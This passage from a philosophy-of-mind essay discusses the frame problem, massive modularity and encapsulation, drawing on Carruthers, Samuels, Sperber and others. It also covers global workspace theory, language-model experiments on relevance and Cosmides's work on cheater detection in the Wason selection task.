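In *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), Carruthers used the same worry about cost to argue for massive modularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the steps:

1. The mind works by computation.
2. Every mental computation has to be tractable, meaning that a person has enough time, energy and other resources to complete it.
3. Only systems with wide-scope encapsulation can compute tractably.
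4. Therefore the mind consists entirely of systems with wide-scope encapsulation.
5. Therefore the mind is probably massively modular.

His earlier paper *Moderately Massive Modularity* argues more briefly that mental processes need restricted access to background knowledge to avoid a "computational explosion", and that the only known way to restrict it is to make them modular.

One reason for expecting an explosion, which Carruthers sketches without fully endorsing, is that a system able to consult any item would need an instruction for every item it might meet. This isn't convincing, because one instruction can cover a whole class of items. For example, a program that alphabetizes names can accept any name without a separate rule for each.

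The philosopher Richard Samuels raised a more general objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. A tractable computation can't go through all the information in the mind, but it doesn't follow that any of that information must be inaccessible to it. Someone with a library card may be able to borrow any of a million books, but she uses the catalogue to choose three. The same objection applies to Fodor's argument, because the amount of computation needed to consult every belief counts against holistic computation only if a holistic thinker has to consult every belief.

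### Two kinds of encapsulation

Carruthers came to accept much of this. In the 2008 version of his chapter, he distinguishes two ways a system can be frugal. It can consult little information, or it can do little processing on the information it consults. A program that reads every belief in search of a direct contradiction consults a lot of information. One that picks out 138 beliefs and draws up their truth table consults little information but needs an enormous amount of processing.

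He also distinguishes wide-scope encapsulation more exactly from Fodor's narrow-scope kind. Under narrow-scope encapsulation, a system cannot reach a particular body of information, most of what the mind contains, while it works. Under wide-scope encapsulation, the system can use only a small part of the mind's information in any one task, but no particular item has to be out of reach.

Narrow-scope encapsulation is like a library where most of the books are locked away from the reader. Wide-scope encapsulation is like a library where she can choose any book but take only five on each visit, so most of the books stay on the shelves each time.

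This settles the ambiguity over whether wide-scope modules have permanently closed areas. On Carruthers's definition they need not, which leaves isotropy intact.

One of his examples of a simple procedure that works in this way is a system for deciding what to do. It starts from the person's strongest desire, P, and searches memory for beliefs of the form "if Q, then P". If it finds one, it checks whether the person can do Q, and if not, it looks for a way to bring Q about. It gives up after a fixed number of beliefs or a fixed time and turns to the next desire. Beliefs about any subject could enter the search, but the system never has to examine them all.

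Another procedure answers questions such as which of two German cities is bigger. It starts with the feature that has been the best guide to size in the past, perhaps having a top-division football team. If only one city has such a team, it picks that city; otherwise it checks the next best feature. Someone who believed that high crime was the best guide would check crime figures first instead. So what the procedure looks up depends on what the person believes, and in principle any belief could affect it.

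Procedures like these access beliefs with little computation. They do not judge a hypothesis against the whole set of beliefs, because they stop once they have a good enough answer. Such a procedure could process Beth's fox hypothesis without adding up the assumptions that the hypothesis needs.

Wide-scope encapsulation is now so easy to satisfy that step 3 of Carruthers's argument is plausible, but the inference to modularity is much weaker. A single general-purpose reasoner with a good catalogue and a rule for when to stop would have wide-scope encapsulation without being a collection of specialists. In *Massively Modular Models of Mind*, Carruthers acknowledges that modules "needn't be encapsulated" in the account his arguments support. They count as modules because they are distinct systems for particular tasks, and his support for that comes mainly from biology. *Nativist Models of the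 Mind* argues that a mind with one general-purpose processor could also solve the problems our ancestors faced, and that there is no reason to prefer either design before looking at the evidence.

Carruthers also argued from artificial intelligence, where he thought nearly everyone trying to build working systems had settled on modular designs. Language models have since weakened that evidence. A modern language model is usually one large network that handles questions on almost every subject. Engineers often connect it to specialised tools, but they did not have to divide its general knowledge into separate modules to make it work.

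### Whether access is the expensive part

Both arguments assume that thinking is computationally demanding because the available store is large. Brooke-Wilson's *How Is Perception Tractable?* (2023) rejects this assumption for perception, the case where encapsulation looked most useful. He argues that perception faces much deeper computational difficulties than accessing information, and that these may make the difficulty of access irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concludes that encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for tractability.

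Two simple cases suggest that encapsulation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a computation to be tractable. A sealed system that uses a truth table to check 138 beliefs for consistency has very little information to consider, but it will never finish. A program that looks up a word in an alphabetical index of a million words could return any entry, yet it needs only about 20 comparisons because each one halves the number of words left. In both cases, the question and the method matter more than the amount of information stored.

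If Brooke-Wilson is right, a sealed visual system must rely on approximations or shortcuts to work, and similar shortcuts might let an unsealed central system work. That would remove a reason to think that central thought has to be modular, and a reason to think it cannot be computation.

However, an index only helps someone who knows what to look up. Alphabetical order works when the search is for a word. Beth had to get from dead hens to a remark that a ferry crew made last winter, which was not indexed under "hens". Samuels and Brooke-Wilson show that a holistic thinker need not search everything, but this leaves open how she finds the right thing. The frame problem then becomes how memory can be indexed for questions nobody foresaw.

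### Specialists and a shared workspace

In *Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem* (2005), Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars made a proposal that does not use the index. They rejected the idea that a central process checks each belief in turn for relevance, and started from Baars's global workspace theory of consciousness, in which many specialised processes run at once without the person's awareness. The processes compete to place a message in a shared store, the workspace, and the winning message goes out to all of them. They respond to it and compete again, and a new message replaces the old one.

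This arrangement reverses the search. No central process has to find the specialist with the relevant fact, because each specialist checks the current message against its own information. A thousand specialists working in parallel take about as long as one. Ana's problem could go as follows:

1. The workspace holds "heavy snow on Thursday", and the airport component responds with "airport closed on Thursday".
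2. The flight component responds to that message with "Ana still away on Thursday night".
3. The medicine component responds with "refill before leaving".
4. A component that stores local news responds with "pharmacists on strike on Wednesday", so she has to go today.

The news component only had to detect that a message about refills concerned pharmacies, and three earlier messages had made that possible. Nobody had marked strikes as relevant to flights. Shanahan and Baars paid particular attention to reasoning by analogy because an analogy can connect any two subjects and so puts the greatest demands on access.

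The evolutionary psychologist H. Clark Barrett made a similar suggestion in 2005, in reply to Fodor's objection that a mind made only of specialists would need a general-purpose router to send each perception to the right one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Barrett suggested that the perceptual systems could pool their results in a common workspace, where each specialist picks up only the inputs that fit it, much as an enzyme binds only to molecules of a certain shape.

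A workspace would let Ana's components share information without opening their private stores. Whether they would then use the right information depends on how their responses compete. The message "refill before leaving" might also prompt the components that store last year's prices, the colour of the shop front and the name of a cousin who is a pharmacist. If the loudest response wins, the cousin's name may beat the information about the strike. If the most important response wins, something has to judge importance in the light of Ana's other beliefs, which is close to the judgement that Fodor thought nobody could explain.

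Evaluating an explanation is harder still. Components can flag a message that contradicts what they store, which gives a rough version of conservatism. But the workspace holds very little at a time, and nothing in the basic design counts how many new assumptions a whole explanation needs. Shanahan and Baars credibly answer the objection that a search would take too long, but their answer to the objection that relevance and simplicity depend on the whole set of beliefs is less complete. Their architecture has also given researchers something to look for inside language models.

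### A specialised language that takes in outside facts

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a specialist to work with facts about any subject. The paper studies theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe and want. Fodor's challenge is especially hard to meet here, because a detective may need any fact to decide whether a witness is lying.

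An earlier computer model by Baker and colleagues shows the difficulty. Given a cartoon of a hungry student walking around a campus, it infers which food truck she prefers and where she thinks each truck is parked. Its judgements closely match people's, but it is not a model of theory of mind alone, because it needs rules about walking distances and brick walls, as well as rules about beliefs and desires, to explain her route.

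Chandra and colleagues' solution is to treat theory of mind as a programming language, and a particular model as a program written in it. Their example is a language called memo, which has special terms such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". Memo's compiler, the software that turns programs into something a computer can run, contains the general rules, including how to choose rationally and how to update a belief on evidence. It contains no information about food trucks. A programmer supplies the map and the walls in ordinary Python code, and the memo program uses them.

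They compare memo with SQL, the standard language for searching databases. SQL can sort and filter tables efficiently, for example to find the ten cheapest flats near a station, but it contains no information about flats until somebody provides a table of them.

Two specialists can also work together in this way. In a well-known experiment, infants watched an object jump towards a target while a screen hid the space beneath the jump. Adults who see this tend to infer a wall behind the screen, since jumping takes effort and a sensible agent would otherwise have gone straight across. Chandra and colleagues reproduced the adult inference by connecting memo to a physics simulator. The simulator calculates where a given push would send the object, while memo models why an agent would choose that push. Different teams had written the two systems independently.

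The authors present memo as a concrete case of wide-scope encapsulation. It has its own fixed rules, but it can receive a small selection of facts about anything. They argue that specialisation also saves work, because each new program has the rules of rational choice built in and is less likely to contain mistakes. A fully general method for reasoning about other agents would need a great deal of computation. They cite a proof that planning in one such framework, in which agents model one another's beliefs, is PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. With memo, a modeller can include only the features that a situation needs.

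The authors acknowledge that they selected the facts in these examples by hand. They put the frame problem in terms of their own model, asking how a mind determines that it should include the fact that brick walls are solid but not the chemistry of bricks.

Their answer builds on work by Wong and colleagues and by Brooke-Wilson. They propose that a general store of knowledge first brings up what seems relevant, and the mind then writes a small program using only that material. To demonstrate this, they gave the language model DeepSeek v4 the memo manual and a brief instruction to choose a programming language and write suitable code. In one problem, Travis lives in San Diego and wants to visit his friend Rachel at a University of California campus. He looks up where she studies and buys a plane ticket. The question is whether he thinks she is at Irvine.

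The language model listed nine campuses and three ways to travel, and scored each combination. Flying to Berkeley got 5 and flying to Irvine, which is close to San Diego, got −2. It then wrote a memo program in which Travis tends to choose the option with the highest score, and memo inferred the campus from the ticket. Before the ticket is taken into account, each campus has a one in nine chance. If the setting for how reliably Travis picks the best option is 1, the scores, given the ticket, reduce Irvine's chance to less than one in a thousand and raise Berkeley's to about 27 per cent. When asked whether it is quicker to drive from Boston to Dartmouth or to Yale, the language model wrote ordinary Python and no memo code, since the question doesn't involve anyone's beliefs.

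This moves the frame problem to the language model without solving it. Everything that Fodor found mysterious happened before memo ran, when the language model had to bring up the campuses, leave out the weather and Rachel's subject, and turn its information about Californian transport into scores. If the problem had added that a landslide had closed every road and railway north of San Diego, a flight to Irvine would be reasonable, but memo would give the same answer unless the language model changed the scores. The language model, the component with access to everything, does the work that Fodor assigned to central systems, and the authors do not explain how it selects what matters.

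Moving the problem is still useful. Fodor believed that nobody had any idea how a computer could draw on general knowledge in this way, and here a computer does it for a few ordinary questions without an exhaustive search. This makes it harder to argue that the task is impossible. However, the paper offers only a few worked examples as a proof of concept and does not measure how often the language model chooses the wrong facts.

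### Putting the frame problem to language models

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to measure this ability directly. The test asks a model to imagine being a city guide and gives it ten facts, including that a building could collapse at any moment, a car has broken down in the street, a shopping mall is giving away ice cream, and the mimosa is in flower in a park. The model must say which facts matter for a route to the library and which it can ignore. It must then revise the route because of roadworks and a closed path, and add a train journey to a museum.

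Oka ran the test five times on each of 13 language models. ChatGPT-4o, one of the 13, scored every answer out of 60 for qualities such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes. ChatGPT o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best of the smaller open models averaged 28.0, and Phi-1 averaged zero.

The scores suggest that the larger models could sort a short list by common sense. They provide little evidence about the frame problem, because the prompt contained all ten facts. Checking ten facts one by one is easy, but the difficulty Fodor had in mind is finding the relevant fact among everything a thinker knows. The prompt also had no map, so answers could not be marked against a correct route. Only a model that was also taking the test marked the answers, and Oka reports no human scores for comparison. The results also do not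 describe current systems, since much more capable models have replaced the ones that Oka tested.

The Travis problem comes closer to Fodor's difficulty because the language model had to supply the facts itself, but a handful of examples is too few to estimate a success rate. A stronger test would scatter thousands of facts through a long record, including one that matters to a later question only through a link nobody has pointed out, as the ferry crew's remark mattered to Beth. The experimenter would then change only that fact and see whether the answer changed too.

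## Arguments from evolution and design for a mind made only of modules

Defenders of massive modularity rely mainly on biology to argue that the mind is made of many specialised systems rather than one general reasoning system. Natural selection builds bodies out of specialised organs, they argue, and there is no reason to expect the mind to be different. Limits on computation restrict how much information a thinker can use at once, but they don't settle whether one system or many do the thinking.

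### Adaptive problems

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave the best-known version of this argument in 1994. Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, reconstructs it before criticising it. The argument starts from adaptive problems, which are problems that kept recurring during evolution and whose solution helped organisms to reproduce, however indirectly. Finding a mate is an adaptive problem, and so is escaping predators for long enough to find one. The argument then goes as follows:

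1. When two adaptive problems need different solutions, a single solution to both will usually be worse than two specialised ones.
2. Specialised mental mechanisms will therefore tend to outperform general ones, and natural selection will favour them.
3. Our ancestors in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, faced a huge range of adaptive problems, including foraging, navigation, raising children, trading favours, and avoiding disease, poisonous plants and incest.
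4. The human mind should therefore contain a large number of specialised mechanisms.

The comparison with the body makes step 1 attractive. In *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection*, Carruthers points out that nobody expects to find one organ that does the work of both the heart and the liver, or a general-purpose sense organ that sees, hears, tastes and smells.

Cosmides and Tooby also made the stronger claim that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have evolved. Such a mind would have to learn what counts as success, and success differs from one area of life to another. Someone who eats a poisonous berry may discover the mistake within hours, but other mistakes produce no signal an individual could learn from.

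Carruthers illustrates this with a hypothesis that Trivers and Willard proposed in 1973. In species where some males have many offspring and others have none, mothers in poor condition should invest more in daughters and mothers in good condition more in sons. He cites a 1991 study of American women by Gaulin and Robbins, in which low-status mothers breastfed daughters longer than sons and high-status mothers did the opposite. No mother could discover this strategy by trial and error, because its benefits would appear only in her grandchildren. If the pattern is real and selection explains it, evolution must have supplied the preference. But a general reasoner could act on an inherited preference too, so the example is better evidence for innate desires than for specialised reasoning.

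### One reasoner and many stores of knowledge

Samuels finds a similar gap in the main argument. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that natural selection produces good solutions, but points out that a solution could be either a mechanism or a body of knowledge. The mechanism might be a circuit used only to identify poisonous plants. The knowledge might be the information that bitter plants are often poisonous, which a general reasoner consults when choosing what to eat. Step 1 supports specialised solutions of either kind, but step 2 requires them to be mechanisms.

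Samuels calls the alternative the library model of cognition. Vision and language may still depend on modules, but one general system, or a small number of them, does the reasoning and forms beliefs by using specialised stores of knowledge, some of them innate. Cosmides and Tooby objected to general systems that treat every problem alike and use only information that is true in all situations. Samuels agrees that specialised systems would outperform a system like that, but a library reasoner would treat plants and people differently because it would use different stores of knowledge for each.

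He adds that even specialised reasoning procedures do not require specialised machinery. His own computer ran a word processor and Tetris, but it was a general-purpose machine. Writers on evolutionary psychology sometimes compare modules to small computers and sometimes to parts of a program, and evidence for modules that are like parts of a program does not establish that any are like small computers.

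The two models are hard to tell apart by experiment. Suppose a woman can no longer reason about animals and plants after a stroke, but reasons normally about everything else. She may have lost a biology module. But Samuels notes that different parts of the brain might store different bodies of knowledge, so she may instead have lost information that a general reasoning system used. Giving her the missing facts might help to decide, because if she could then reason about animals normally, her reasoning system was probably intact.

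Samuels shows only that the argument from adaptive problems gives no reason to prefer massive modularity to the library model, not that the library model is true. The choice between the two matters for the unity of a mind, because a single reasoner could use facts about snow and facts about medicine together, while in a mind made only of modules, several systems would have to cooperate to reach the same conclusion.

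### Modules the size of a concept

The anthropologist Dan Sperber took modularity further than most of its defenders. In 1994 he proposed that modules exist in all sizes, down to that of a single concept, and that they make up the whole mind. A person might have one module for thoughts about dogs and another for thoughts about money. In *In Defense of Massive Modularity* (2001), Sperber recalls that even Tooby gently warned him against going too far.

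Sperber uses the difference between a module's inputs and its database to dispute Fodor's view of a simple device that takes any two beliefs of the form "P" and "if P, then Q" and adds the belief that Q. Fodor does not count this device as encapsulated because it works on beliefs about any subject, but Sperber does because it uses no information except the two beliefs. The device will add Q even if the person knows that Q is false, whereas a more sensible system would reconsider P.

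Sperber suggests that a mind made of such devices need not reason badly, because the devices compete. When he looks out of the window and sees a wet street, he normally infers that it has rained. But if he remembers that somebody washes the street on the first day of every month, and that today is the first, he suspends the inference. No supervisor has to make this decision. Several modules are ready to respond to the wet street, but there are resources for only some of them. If the fact about street washing is prominent, the process that uses it is more likely to get the resources. The mind as a whole can therefore respond to context even though each module follows its own fixed rule. Sperber presents this as a possibility that Fodor had not ruled out, and admits that it is only a vague line of investigation.

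Tiny modules are hard to reconcile with the argument from evolution. Sperber accepts that modularity would be trivial if every distinct mechanism counted as a module, and he suggests that a module might also have to be a separate adaptation with its own evolutionary history. A module for the concept of an airport cannot meet that condition. He could say that natural selection produced a system for making concept modules, which each person then fills through learning. But then the adaptation is that system, and since it can make a module for airports or anything else, it looks rather like general learning.

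Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, doubt that even much older abilities evolved separately. They use Sterelny and Griffiths's distinction between mosaic and connected traits. Skin colour is a plausible mosaic trait, because it can change while the rest of the body stays much the same. Having two lungs is a connected trait, because it depends on the genes and developmental processes that make the whole body symmetrical, so selection can change the number of lungs only by changing much else. If mental abilities are connected traits, selection cannot shape a cheater-detection module without altering other abilities.

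In a 1995 study, Finlay and Darlington compared brains across mammals and found that the sizes of different brain structures change together in a predictable way. This makes it less likely that selection enlarged one region to serve one ability. However, selection could perhaps change the wiring of two regions separately while their sizes still changed together. The study is therefore evidence against the simplest picture of independent evolution, but it does not rule out independent modules.

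Woodward and Cowie also reject the assumption that each function has its own mechanism. Feathers first kept animals warm and only later helped them to fly. A single function can also use several mechanisms, as depth perception does when it relies on partly separate ones for cues such as texture and the difference between the two eyes' images. Carruthers accepts much of this and expects modules to be clumsy combinations of older parts, some of which several modules share. But the more parts two modules share, the harder it is for selection to improve one without affecting the other.

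Specialised mechanisms are also not guaranteed to be better than general ones. Woodward and Cowie cite evidence that the climate and social life of early humans were unstable, which would have favoured quick learning over fixed solutions. It is hard to know how strong that pressure was, because thinking leaves few clear traces in fossils. Woodward and Cowie compare speculating about ancestral problems to working out how a fossil bird fed when its head is missing. Without knowing that the bird had a woodpecker's reinforced beak and skull, nobody could tell that it needed to get at insects under bark.

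### Arguments from design and from animals

In *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), Carruthers offers a more general argument, which does not depend on any list of ancestral problems. Wilson (2008), in *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*, summarises it:

1. Biological systems are designed systems, constructed in small steps.
2. Complex systems of this kind need to have a massively modular organisation.
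3. The human mind is a complex biological system.
4. So the human mind has a massively modular organisation.

Here "designed" usually means shaped by natural selection. The argument goes back to Herbert Simon's idea of nearly decomposable systems, which McClamrock used against Fodor. If every part of a system depended closely on every other part, a change that improved one would probably damage the rest. Selection can improve a system more easily when its parts can change one at a time.

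Wilson tests the argument by replacing "biological" with "physical". The mind is also a complex physical system, but nothing follows, because physical systems in general are not designed. So the original argument depends little on complexity and almost entirely on what design requires, which in turn depends on the meaning of "module". If a module is just a component, step 2 is plausible, but the conclusion is only that the mind has many parts. If modules must also be cut off from most information, step 2 is much harder to support, because parts that can change separately need not have separate information. For example, a company can replace its whole accounts department without reorganising the others, even though the accountants can see every department's records.

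The simpler argument, from animals, is that animal minds are massively modular, human minds evolved from animal minds by small additions, and so human minds are massively modular too. Carruthers's evidence includes insects that seem to have beliefs and goals. For instance, a desert ant keeps track of the distance and direction to its nest, and can use the same information to carry food home or to go back for more. He also cites separate visual systems for identifying objects and for locating them, and separate systems for different kinds of memory.

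Wilson replies that most of this evidence shows only that animal minds have organised parts. Apart from those working on animal navigation, almost none of the researchers Carruthers relies on presented their findings as support for even a moderately strong form of modularity. Apart from the claims about invertebrates, most of the research covers a narrow range of species, from rats to primates, and some of it was done mainly on humans.

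Wilson's most important objection is that many changes together can turn a massively modular mind into a non-modular one, even though one small change cannot. An archipelago is still an archipelago after a bridge joins two of its islands, but after enough bridges the islands may function as one town. Wilson puts at least five million years of change between human minds and those of other living animals. It is still reasonable to expect that people inherited many specialised systems. But Carruthers himself thinks that language, one of the additions that makes human minds different, combines the results of many modules. On his own account, then, at least one addition made a large connection between modules.

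### How the notion of a module thinned out

As the claim that everything is modular spread, the requirements for being a module became weaker. Carruthers's 2006 account drops speed, shallow outputs, innateness and encapsulation from Fodor's list. On this account, a module is a separable system that has a particular function, operates automatically, has its own neural structures and may have inner workings that other systems cannot access. Carruthers expects nearly all modules to be domain specific, though in *Practical reasoning in a modular mind* he denies that a module must be restricted to one subject matter.

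In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban use "module" as evolutionary psychologists usually do, for a system with an evolved function, and add only that its inputs can be defined formally. They compare central modules to an internet search engine, which can access the whole web but processes what it finds in a specialised way.

Barrett and Kurzban also argue that a system can be closed to one kind of information and open to others. In an experiment by Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986), people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like faeces, although they knew it was fudge. Critics objected that people would eat it for a small payment. Barrett and Kurzban reply that people who enjoy fudge would need no payment if the knowledge had removed their disgust. The system that produces disgust seems closed to that knowledge, while the decision whether to eat is open to both disgust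 and money.

| Account | What a module is | What "the mind is all modules" rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor, 1983 | A system largely sealed off from other information, and usually fast, automatic and innate | Central systems that can draw on most of what a person knows |
| Carruthers, 2006 | A separable, automatic system with its own function and neural structures | One general reasoner that forms beliefs on every subject |
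| Barrett and Kurzban, 2006 | An evolved system with a specialised function and definable inputs | A single undifferentiated process, or general learning without evolved specialisation |

Wilson thinks that Carruthers's weaker notion of a module is close to empty. He compares it to Claytons, a non-alcoholic drink advertised in Australia in the 1980s as the drink for people who were not having a drink. He objects that Carruthers drops some features merely because processes such as reasoning might lack them, and that this method would eventually remove every feature on Fodor's list.

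Barrett and Kurzban's account is even more permissive. They count a rule that works on any "if–then" statement as domain specific, because it accepts only statements of that form. By the same standard, the general reasoner in Samuels's library could be a module whose inputs are sentences. The claim that the mind is all modules would then be compatible with its main alternative.

The claim still has some content, because a theory about a system's function predicts which inputs will affect it, and experiments can test those predictions. But the claim no longer limits how information moves through the mind. Barrett and Kurzban expect central systems to combine information from many sources, and they think natural selection would favour systems that respond to the "global" state of the mind.

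### Getting information to the right module

If each module handles only certain inputs, something apparently has to send it the right ones. Fodor illustrates this input problem with a mind that has one module for triangles and another for squares. Before either can start, some mechanism has to tell the triangles from the squares. That mechanism must accept both shapes, so it is less specialised than the modules it serves. Adding another module to sort the mechanism's inputs only raises the same problem for the new module.

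In *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* (2005), Barrett tries to stop this regress by comparing modules to enzymes. Fodor assumes that information travels to modules through fixed pipes, with a sorter at each junction. If modules instead pick their own inputs from a common pool, as enzymes do, no sorter is needed. Similarly, eyes and ears are both exposed to light and sound, but nothing has to direct the light to the eyes, because ears do not respond to it.

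This answer works well for inputs with a recognisable form. A triangle module could respond to three connected edges and ignore everything else. But it is less clear how a module could recognise an input by its meaning. According to Barrett and Kurzban, systems for choosing food process only representations relevant to nutritional value. A remark that the fridge was off all weekend is relevant to whether the chicken is safe to eat, but it doesn't mention food. Unless another process first infers that the chicken may have spoiled, the food module has no input it can recognise. Since Barrett and Kurzban insist that brains can select inputs only by their formal properties, they need to explain how representations with the right form arise.

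Other modules could supply the missing steps, as Ana's components did in the workspace, until one added "the chicken has gone off", which the food module could recognise. A pool therefore makes sorters unnecessary as long as some chain of modules leads from the original fact to the module that needs it. Without such a chain, the fact has no effect, even though it is in the pool.

### Joining thoughts from different domains

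Even when information reaches the right modules, it may remain divided among them. People can combine ideas from almost any subjects, as in Carruthers's example of supposing that there is a red dragon on the roof dreaming of diamonds. If different modules handle animals, buildings and dreams, some process has to join their contents into one thought. The domain integration problem is to explain how this happens.

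One solution is to allow a non-modular space for combining thoughts within an otherwise modular mind, an option for which Carruthers cites a 2001 paper by Cosmides and Tooby themselves. He prefers to give the job to the language faculty, which even Fodor regards as a module. People can talk about whatever they think, so the language faculty must already receive results from every module that forms thoughts. It also both produces and understands sentences. In *Moderately Massive Modularity*, Carruthers describes the process roughly as follows:

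1. A module for the layout of spaces delivers a thought, which the language faculty expresses as "The object is in the corner with the long wall to the left".
2. A module for the properties of objects delivers another thought, which becomes "The object is in the corner near the red wall".
3. Because grammar allows phrases to be added inside other phrases, the language faculty can form one sentence with both descriptions.
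4. The person hears this sentence in inner speech. The language faculty interprets it as it would somebody else's words, and makes its content available to the modules again.
5. The modules draw new conclusions from it, and these can enter further sentences.

His main evidence comes from experiments on how people find their way after becoming disoriented. He acknowledges that it is difficult to explain how people also reason with combined thoughts, invent combinations that no module has supplied, and use these abilities to plan. He suggests that existing modules, with small adjustments, could do the further reasoning, and that a capacity for supposing things, which children develop through pretend play, could explain invention. He only hopes that planning can be explained in a similar way.

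Woodward and Cowie think that the whole strategy fails. They argue that modules can produce sensible behaviour together only if a fixed hierarchy or a special module combines their outputs. A fixed hierarchy could not handle the variety of decisions that people face. A special module would have to judge which outputs matter, decide what outcome is desirable, and work out how to achieve it. It would then be, in effect, Fodor's central system, and would still face the frame problem.

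Woodward and Cowie's objection shows the limits of grammar. Grammar lets us join "the fridge was off" to "the chicken is for dinner", but it equally lets us join it to "the neighbours have a piano". Because grammar can combine any contents, some other process must select the useful combinations. Carruthers could appeal to competition, as Sperber does, in which case no single component would do the selecting. Woodward and Cowie's two options omit this possibility.

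Another doubt is whether the format has to be language. Carruthers mentions a man with a severe loss of grammar who could still understand other people's thoughts and find the fault in a complex machine. Each ability might belong to a single module, so the case does not refute him. But if the man could also work out that a colleague would use the machine because she wrongly believed it was safe, he would be combining thoughts about minds and machines without much help from grammar.

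### Whether the two sides disagree

In 2022 the psychologists David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argued that the debate about massive modularity rests on a confusion, because the two sides describe the mind at different levels of analysis. Egeland disagreed in 2024.

A passage in Sperber's 2001 chapter helps to explain how such a confusion could arise. In everyday life we say that a person thinks and can use whatever she remembers. Psychologists who describe mental mechanisms draw diagrams of boxes, each with a limited job and limited information, and none of these boxes is the thinker. Sperber suggests that an optimist would say the whole network thinks and has access to all the information in the system.

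On this view, Fodor can be right that a person forms beliefs in the light of everything she knows, and Sperber can be right that each mechanism uses only a little of it, because Fodor's claim is about the person and Sperber's is about the mechanisms. In his question about the moon, "Who is this I?", Fodor is looking for a component that corresponds to the person, but the person may correspond to the organisation of all the components.

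The distinction does not remove every disagreement. The library model and massive modularity both describe mechanisms, and they differ on whether one mechanism or many do the reasoning. Fodor claimed that no collection of local computations could produce the sensitivity to context that people show, while Sperber claims that competition among them might. They disagree about whether one level of description can explain another, and distinguishing the levels explicitly clarifies that disagreement without settling it.

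### Could modules form beliefs together?

Together, Barrett's pool, Sperber's competition and Carruthers's inner speech come close to the global workspace that Shanahan and Baars proposed. Carruthers has an example of how modules might reach a belief through such exchanges. It concerns judging whether somebody is lying, which Currie and Sterelny had argued in 1999 that a module cannot do. Max's confederate says he withdrew money from their London bank today. Max might doubt this because it is a public holiday in London, because there was a blackout there, or because somebody saw the confederate in New York at lunchtime, and almost any other fact could matter too.

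Carruthers replies that a module for understanding other minds needs only a few principles of its own. A statement is a lie if the speaker believes it is false, and people generally know whether they have just done something as memorable as going to the bank. The module can therefore replace the question "Is he lying?" with "Did he withdraw the money?", which other systems can help answer. One of them supplies the information that the banks were closed, and the module concludes that the confederate lied. The resulting belief depends on both systems, even though the module has no information about bank holidays and the other system has no concept of a lie.

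The blackout or the sighting in New York could have answered the same question, so the modules do not need a list of relevant facts made in advance. Together, the modules could satisfy the weakest reading of holism, on which anything the person believes could affect any other belief. This requires that modules share the contents of their conclusions, that other modules can use those contents, and that every belief can be shared in some way. The mind would fall short of holism to the extent that its modules held beliefs that no message could bring out.

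As in the global workspace, whether the relevant facts usually affect beliefs depends on the competition among messages. Carruthers suggests that principles of salience and relevance could produce a "virtual executive", so that the modules behave as if something were directing them. Sperber and Deirdre Wilson define the relevance of information by the effects that processing it would have on a person's thinking and the effort that would take. It is possible to build a system in which messages compete on this basis, but it is not yet clear that it would find distant connections as often as people do.

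Sperber also claims that relevance would favour simplicity and conservatism, the properties that Fodor thought a system could judge only by considering its beliefs as a whole. There is some reason to expect this, since an explanation that needs three new assumptions will often take more effort to process than one that needs a single assumption, and so will often lose the competition. But effort also depends on familiarity, and a man who has spent years reading about conspiracies may find an elaborate plot easier to process than a simple explanation that is new to him. Competition might therefore imitate holistic evaluation fairly well in ordinary cases and fail badly in others, as human judgement often does.

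Massive modularity is therefore compatible with holistic belief formation, at least in the senses of access and use, provided that modules need not be encapsulated in Fodor's sense and that they share their findings. The same modules would form a federation if they passed on only verdicts, as Ana's four components did when each reported only "no". A mind with a single general reasoner could also be divided if the reasoner could consult only one store of knowledge at a time and carried nothing from one to the next.

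## Experiments on reasoning, brain damage and brain networks

Most of the experiments that psychologists have offered for or against modules in central thought test specialisation. They test whether people reason better about some subjects than others, whether brain damage can remove one ability and spare a similar one, or whether different subjects activate different brain areas. Few test what modules pass to one another. To test encapsulation, an experimenter also has to make sure that a person knows a relevant fact, and then find out whether a particular process uses it.

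### Looking for cheaters

In 1966 the British psychologist Peter Wason introduced the selection task, a puzzle about testing a rule. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. Participants have to say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is the D and the 7, because only a D paired with some other number would break the rule. Most people choose the D and the 3, but the 3 can't break the rule whatever letter is behind it.

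Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002) report in *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange* that only 5 to 30 per cent of people usually get such problems right, even after lessons in logic or when offered a reward for success. The figure rises to between 65 and 80 per cent when the rule sets a condition on a benefit, for example that anyone who borrows a car must fill its tank. The logic is the same, and the cards to turn over are those for a person who borrowed the car and a person who did not fill the tank.

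Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, explained this difference by natural selection. People who trade favours need to notice anyone who takes a benefit without meeting the condition attached to it, so she expected selection to have produced rules of inference for noticing this. Other psychologists had proposed that familiar rules remind people of violations they have seen, or that people learn general rules about permission from experience. Cosmides designed eight tests on which her theory and its rivals made different predictions, and reported that all eight supported hers. She did not test whether people are born with the specialised rules or acquire them.

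In one pair of experiments, a man called Big Kiku makes an offer to four others. In the first version, he says that if a man gets a tattoo on his face, Big Kiku will give him cassava root. In the second, he says that if he gives a man cassava root, the man must get a tattoo. Each card records whether one man got the tattoo and whether he got the food.

| Visible side of the card | Could it reveal that Big Kiku cheated? | Could it break the first rule? | Could it break the second rule? |
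|---|---|---|---|
| Tattoo | Yes | Yes | No |
| No tattoo | No | No | Yes |
| Cassava root | No | No | Yes |
| No cassava root | Yes | Yes | No |

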